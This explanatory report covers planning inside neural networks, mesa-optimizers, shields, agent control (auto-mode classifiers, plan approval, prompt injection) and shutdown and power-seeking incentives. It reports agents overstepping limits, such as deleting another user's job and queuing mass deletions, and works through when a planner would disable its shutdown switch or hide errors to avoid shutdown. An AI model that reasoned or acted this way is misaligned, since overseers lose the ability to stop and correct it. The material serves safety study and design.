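- **Information flow:** One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
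- **Probing:** A simple probe predicted the third move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. However, Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. The 92% figure also applies only to hard puzzles that have one clearly best line and that Leela solves, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions.

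*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, but even for the seventh they did better than on a random network. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is some evidence that Leela compares the lines, since we would expect it if the later consequences of both affected the choice.

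Cruz says the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. One attention head matters most in positions that lead to checkmate and another in positions that don't, which suggests a set of specialised routines. But the checkmate head seems to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves five to seven, which counts against a separate memorised rule for each distance.

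### A Sokoban network that builds plans

The evidence for comparison is stronger in Sokoban, the box-pushing game that Searchformer also learned. Bush and colleagues studied a small network that learned the game from rewards, without an explicit transition model. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next step.

For each square, their probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

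They then changed the agent's plans by altering its activations. In 200 levels with a short path and a long one, they made the network represent never stepping on the short path and starting along the long one. The agent took the long path and solved the level 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. A similar change made it push a box by a longer route 56–81% of the time.

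*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds these plans. The network stores them in 59 channels, each a grid with one value per square. Most of these channels represent movement in a particular direction. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

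The network's weights extend a route square by square, so they act as part of a learned transition model. At a wall, the network produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase the last few steps, which is a form of backtracking. When two routes for a box compete, the more strongly active one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

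This network therefore represents future actions, chooses between alternatives and acts on the result. But it has none of the guarantees of A*, and it doesn't seem to add up the cost of a route. It usually picks the shorter route because that one connects the box to the target first, much as in breadth-first search. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

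The network may also lose a valid plan if the plan is too long. It was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

The number of layers in a transformer can limit how far ahead it can search in one pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a depth-first search that a transformer with k layers can carry out with a look-ahead horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3), which is 9 for six layers and 129 for ten. A conventional search program can continue until it runs out of time or memory.

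### Weaker evidence from language models

Huginn is a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can reason without writing. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly, and after each pass researchers can read which answer it would give. Cui and Ye tested it on 260 questions with four possible answers each, using 30 passes per attempt, and reported that it backtracked in 32% of cases. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, a different one later did the same, and the model ended on the later answer.

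For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of reversals.

These reversals are weak evidence of search. The four answers came with the question, so the model didn't have to generate alternatives or predict where they would lead. Cui and Ye also changed only the questions and answers, not the activations. A model that gradually improved one estimate would sometimes change its leading answer too. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn on arithmetic and found little evidence of structured reasoning in its activations, though the tests don't rule it out.

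Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in ordinary language models by intervening on their activations. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters activates features for "accountant", which make it write "an" instead of "a". Switching off such features made "an" less likely in cases like this. However, choosing an article to suit one coming word doesn't require comparing alternatives. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead, though much larger models may plan further.

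*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found traces of alternatives in its models, which encoded more information about correct branches they had not taken than about unrelated decoys. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) designed a stricter test, using pairs of small worlds where the chosen action stayed the same and only the rules for the unchosen options differed. In 52.1% of cases, a probe correctly identified which unchosen option could continue, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Sion points out that this doesn't show the model failed to represent the difference, because the probe may have missed it.

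### Chess solutions that disappear before the output

A network can also compute a good move by look-ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied the network's final move-choosing stage to the activations after each layer, which shows which move it would choose if it stopped there.

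The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. In some of its failures, a middle layer had already ranked the correct solution first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 such puzzles for closer study. The correct line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of those were mates in two.

#### Look-ahead still works

A middle layer might find the right move by luck or by a simple rule, so the researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the single connection between the squares of the third and first moves lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still favoured the correct move, but other parts of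 the network outweighed it.

Leela also has an output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output predicted a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

#### Cautious chess

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead of a check or capture. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to "safety priors", learned preferences for cautious chess such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. These priors are unrelated to preventing harm to people, and here they make the network miss wins.

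The researchers measured the preferences using the hand-written scores for king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while the late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution remained until the network's last feed-forward step.

The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. This made its output depend less on the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from the general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes helped much less.

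The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering did more than restore discarded solutions. Puzzles often require a sacrifice, so a bolder player would do better on them even if it had no discarded solutions to restore.

#### What training would have asked for

Leela's caution usually helps, but it seems to have carried over to positions where it doesn't. The network trains to match how often tree search visits each move, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution, but they most likely never came up.

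Leaving out the late layers would make the network much weaker overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2268, and the version one layer shorter had 1670. Tree search can also solve the forgotten puzzles if it runs long enough, though it takes longer because the network gives the correct move a low probability.

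The causal tests cover only one chess network, but they show that a wrong answer doesn't prove a network can't find the right one. A safety test that measures only outputs could also miss an ability this way.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

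"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to aim for doors or for red things, and either goal would score equally well in training. In a building with blue doors and other red objects, the second goal would lead it to the wrong place. Search makes this more serious because the agent could work out new and effective ways to reach the wrong thing. An agent with only stored patterns would be more likely to fail in a less organised way.

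The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it is a mesa-optimizer and that its learned values differ from its reward. Training subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the activations that represent a route don't reflect its length. This difference is harmless because the network usually takes the shorter route anyway. The example shows that an internal planner can have values that don't match its training reward, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce dangerous values.

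It is also debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly. Targets produce positive activations, walls produce negative ones, and the preference for short routes comes from the timing. No single part scores a finished plan. *Searching for Search* argues that even the term "search" in this definition is unclear, since search algorithms vary much more than the usual examples suggest.

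Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer in an unfamiliar situation to keep pursuing its internal objective, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. In the forgotten puzzles, however, Leela's look-ahead favours the winning move, but its final choice follows a cautious habit. So finding a search process in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. This result doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues' account, because nobody has shown that Leela's look-ahead is a complete optimizer with its own objective.

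A network could also pursue a harmful goal without searching. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. Finding no internal search in a network would therefore not show that it is safe.

### Changing what a network searches for

If a network contains a search process, researchers might be able to give that process a different goal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the search process and the network's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, and make that concept the goal of the search. The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of this kind and a general search process that can take different goals.

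If both assumptions hold, developers would set the network's goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

People give one another new goals all the time. For example, a colleague of Wentworth's had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad before Christmas, among many other tasks. Wentworth argues that people must therefore have a search process that can take almost any goal as input, and thinks capable AI systems may have one too.

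Commenters on the proposal objected that efficient search depends on heuristics designed for a particular goal. If someone wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its evaluation of which positions win would be little help. The delivery task has the same problem. With the parcel aboard in the depot, the earlier heuristic estimates that delivery to the office will take five minutes. If the goal changes to the hall, delivery takes only three minutes, so the heuristic overestimates and is no longer admissible.

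Wentworth replied that a general search process can create new heuristics by simplifying the problem, as traditional planners do. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic between any two points. Another commenter pointed out that a network might compare only ten plans, in which case most of the important decisions happen when it generates those ten. Changing the goal used to compare them would then have little effect.

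Experiments give some support to the idea that goals can be changed inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed where a network headed in a maze by editing a single activation. But they found that the network pursued several goals depending on the context and represented them redundantly in different places, so there was no single goal to replace. The Sokoban interventions changed the agent's route but not its task.

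Even if researchers found the search inside a network, changing it might not be enough. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead already favours the right move, but other preferences override it, so researchers would also have to find and change those preferences.

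## Constraining, stopping and redirecting a planner

An explicit planner is easier to control than a neural network because its list of actions, search loop, finished plan and goal test are separate parts. A person can delete an action, halt the loop, read the plan before it runs or replace the goal. Language agents offer some version of each control, but often without the conditions that make it reliable in a classical planner.

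### Removing actions with a shield

A programmer can ban the lift in the delivery task by deleting one action. Many safety rules are harder to enforce, because the same action can be safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the danger may appear only several steps later. For example, a rule against driving off a cliff must stop the car before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield that looks ahead and removes dangerous actions while the danger can still be avoided.

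In the main example, a controller learns to fill a hot-water tank while using little energy. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds each time it opens or closes. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The designers compute the shield as a game between the controller and the tank:

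1. They combine the safety rules with a rough model of how the water level can change. This gives 602 game states.
2. They mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
3. They also mark a state as lost if the tank can force a loss from there whatever the controller does, and repeat this until they find no more such states.
4. While the controller runs, the shield removes every action that could lead to a lost state.

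The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to its limit. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because people can draw off 3 litres while the valve is closed.

This protection works from the first day of training and with any learning method, because it doesn't rely on what the controller has learned. However, the model of the tank must be accurate. If someone fits a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The rules also cover only the water level and the valve, so the shield wouldn't stop the heater from making the water scalding.

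### Ordinary commands with harmful effects

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deny rules that work like removing actions from a planner. According to Anthropic, a matching rule blocks a command even in the mode that skips permission prompts. However, there are many ways to do the same thing on a command line. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can write a short Python program that deletes them.

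Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python or JavaScript without asking. Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing every command.

Some harmful actions are hard to forbid because the command is routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A planner whose states don't record who owns each job can't distinguish deleting the user's job from deleting someone else's. Websites pose the same problem, since clicking an ordinary link may cancel a subscription.

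Auto mode therefore uses a second language model, a classifier, to judge each risky command in context. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, including the contents of any script the agent wrote. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. In an early test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

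In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. So the state needed to enforce the rule includes what the user meant, which no file on the machine records.

An agent can also take a harmful action after seeing the fact that makes it harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where that fact isn't on the page with the final button. In one set of runs, a DeepSeek agent always received the page with the fact before deciding, but it still confirmed the harmful action in 39–87% of runs, depending on which page contained the fact.

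### Stopping a search and stopping an agent

A person can stop a classical search at any moment without changing the world, but plain A* has no plan to return until it finishes. An anytime algorithm finds a plan quickly and then improves it while time allows. Anytime Repairing A*, from 2003, does this by running weighted A* with a large weight W, then lowering W in steps. It reuses earlier results instead of starting each search from scratch.

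In the delivery task, for example, the search uses the earlier heuristic that lets the robot appear beside the parcel. Once the robot is in the depot with the parcel, the search compares two ways to continue. Taking the lift leads to the office after 8 minutes, with 1 minute still to go. Driving leads to the hall after 5 minutes, with an estimated 3 minutes to go.

| Weight W | Score for the lift | Score for the hall | Plan returned |
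|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 + 3 × 1 = 11 | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 | Lift, 9 minutes |
| 1 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Hall, 8 minutes |

If someone stops the program after the first row, it can return the nine-minute lift plan and a bound on how much faster another plan could be. The lowest unweighted score left in the frontier is 8, so no plan takes less than 8 minutes, and the lift plan is at most a minute longer than the fastest plan. A language model interrupted halfway through its reasoning may have no plan yet, and any plan it has mentioned has no such bound.

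Stopping an agent that is already acting is a different problem, because its last action can keep having effects after it is switched off. Suppose someone switches off the water-tank controller just after it opens the valve, with 90 litres in the tank. The valve stays open, and the tank can overflow five seconds later. To stop safely, the controller must close the valve before shutting down, and the designer has to provide for that in advance.

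Software agents also start tasks that can keep running after the agent is stopped. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of training in progress. Auto mode blocked the commands. If they had gone through, stopping Claude afterwards would not have cancelled the queued deletions.

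Auto mode stops automatically after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. It then hands decisions back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This prevents further actions but doesn't repair damage from earlier ones. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats repair as a separate task. In it, people watch two videos of agents trying to limit harm that has already begun, and judge the agents only by what they completed.

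### The case for tools that only advise

A planner can also stop before acting and show its plan to a person. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI could work this way permanently. He made the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of the organisation now called MIRI.

Karnofsky's example of a "tool" was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an "agent" both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool explains the action and its likely effects to a person, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can keep the calculation and replace the execution. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question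 and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, since it has no goal that depends on the user's choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation, replied that explaining a plan is a hard problem. Deep Blue's complete reason for moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of positions, so a tool has to select what to show. If it selects statements that will turn out to be accurate, it might show a patient a prediction of certain death, and the patient might give up and die as predicted. If it selects whatever leads to the best outcome, it might show the user false predictions. Yudkowsky argued that a safe tool would need much of the same expertise as a safe agent, but he didn't claim that tools were the wrong choice.

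Gwern made two further objections in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed, so competitors will remove the human. The second is that agents can learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Gwern also expected people to check a tool less as they came to trust it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool finds may be to put the tool in charge, since it is one of the user's most capable resources.

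The economic prediction has held up well. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the industry's move towards agents to user demand. But an agent doesn't have to act all the time, and these products still offer Karnofsky's separation as an optional step.

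### What people miss when they approve plans

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can't edit files until the engineer accepts its plan. An example plan from Anthropic lists the files to change, the order of work, the risks and the tests for success. The system logs the plan, its revisions and who accepted it. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar mode, in which the agent can only read, search and write its own plans.

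Accepting such a plan determines less of what the agent will do than accepting a classical plan does. The delivery robot's plan lists five exact actions, and the robot does nothing else. A step such as "add the status endpoint" (an address where other programs can request information) leaves the agent to choose many commands later, which the engineer doesn't see before accepting the plan.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans because they want the agent to do something else, though, rather than because they spotted a danger.

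Anthropic measured how well people review single commands by hiring 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding the human check to auto mode would have caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

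The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than engineers working on their own code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But we would expect the decline during a session if Gwern's argument is right.

Reviewing a whole plan also has problems. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some participants didn't notice that an agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model had refined it, without getting better at judging whether it was correct. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe paying less attention to agents but didn't necessarily notice it as it happened.

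### The same search for any goal

A search algorithm works the same way whatever its goal is. Suppose a thief replaces "office" with "loading bay" in the delivery robot's goal test. A* then finds the fastest way to steal the parcel, and its proof of optimality still applies. A goal that is easy to replace therefore helps anyone who can replace it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that an agent's intelligence has no intrinsic connection with its final goals.

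The operating system can restrict who changes a classical planner's goal. But a language agent reads the user's request and the text of a web page through the same network, so hostile text, like the product reviews described earlier, can redirect the agent to a different task. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require access to the program or its settings.

Auto mode's classifier doesn't read web pages or files, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. It can still compare a planned action, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, with what the user asked for. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude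 model, so an attacker who could practise on the new ones might do better, as attackers did with each new version of KataGo.

Retargeting a network's internal search, if it ever works, would raise the same question of who controls the goal.

### When disabling the switch scores higher

Even a planner with the intended goal may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the planner will succeed unless someone shuts it down first, which has a probability of 0.2. Disabling the switch prevents a shutdown but reduces the planner's payoff by 0.05. Its expected payoff is then 0.95, compared with 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone.

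- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.
- Disabling it is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

With these values, the planner disables the switch whenever the probability of shutdown is greater than the penalty for preventing it. This doesn't require a desire to survive, because shutdown matters here only as a way to fail.

The result changes if the switch is outside the planner's model. The planner then calculates that it will succeed either way, so it compares 1 with 0.95 and leaves the switch alone. It also leaves the switch alone if no available action affects it. Both conditions hold for the delivery robot, because its twelve states don't include a switch and it can only move between rooms, pick the parcel up and put it down.

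An agent with access to a command line may meet neither condition. It can read about the program that monitors it and may be able to stop that program. Anthropic's auto mode is meant to block actions such as turning off logging or changing the agent's own permission settings. Putting the switch on a machine the agent can't reach is safer, because it doesn't rely on recognising every dangerous command.

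An agent can still undermine the shutdown switch through permitted actions, by keeping its operator from knowing when to use it. If the agent can hide an error without losing any reward, and this lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.2 to 0.05, hiding the error also has an expected value of 0.95, even though the switch still works.

Designers could instead give the planner a score of v for being shut down. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 + 0.2v, which exceeds 0.95 when v is greater than 0.75. With v = 0.9, the planner leaves the switch alone. But on a harder task, where it has only a 60% chance of success even without interruption, it would score higher by shutting itself down immediately. Like other hand-set scores, this one can fail when the task changes.

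### How many goals favour avoiding shutdown

The calculation covers one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens across many goals. It uses a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability for each result of an action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions that collect as much reward as possible.

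Suppose an agent can go to room A, go to room B or shut down, and then stays in that state forever. The three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would have the highest reward in only 1% of orders.

The general theorem covers every way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states. For any given state, at least as many of these arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying there. An agent that has shut down can't go elsewhere, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

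Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by how well an agent starting there could do on average across reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain, R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of ⅔. A second theorem, which holds at any discount rate, shows that under certain conditions on the environment's structure, an action tends to be optimal if it leads to all the options that another action leads to, and more.

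These results assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward and can never restart. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledge that designers choose reward functions deliberately, which makes some much more likely than others.

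*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the counting argument with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with eight connected states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep. Once the agent enters this group, it can never leave. With the two rooms, there are now ten places to settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

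If that is right, designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and eight. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast, though it doesn't affect their proofs.

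Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is far from seizing control of humanity. Most people find money useful but don't rob banks, because they care about other things too. GPT-4o said no when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would behave. The agents in *SEAM* often went ahead with harmful actions after receiving the fact that should have stopped them.

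Tarsney defends a narrower claim, using decision trees in which an agent can have any preferences over final outcomes. Power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a key to the workshop gives an agent more power than a key to the library depends on what the agent wants to do. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, since that would help with nearly any goal.

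The shutdown calculation applies to any planner that assigns value to success, predicts that shutdown would prevent it, and has an easy enough way to avoid shutdown. It doesn't rely on counting goals. Designers can check the last condition for a particular agent by testing whether any command it can run reaches the shutdown switch.
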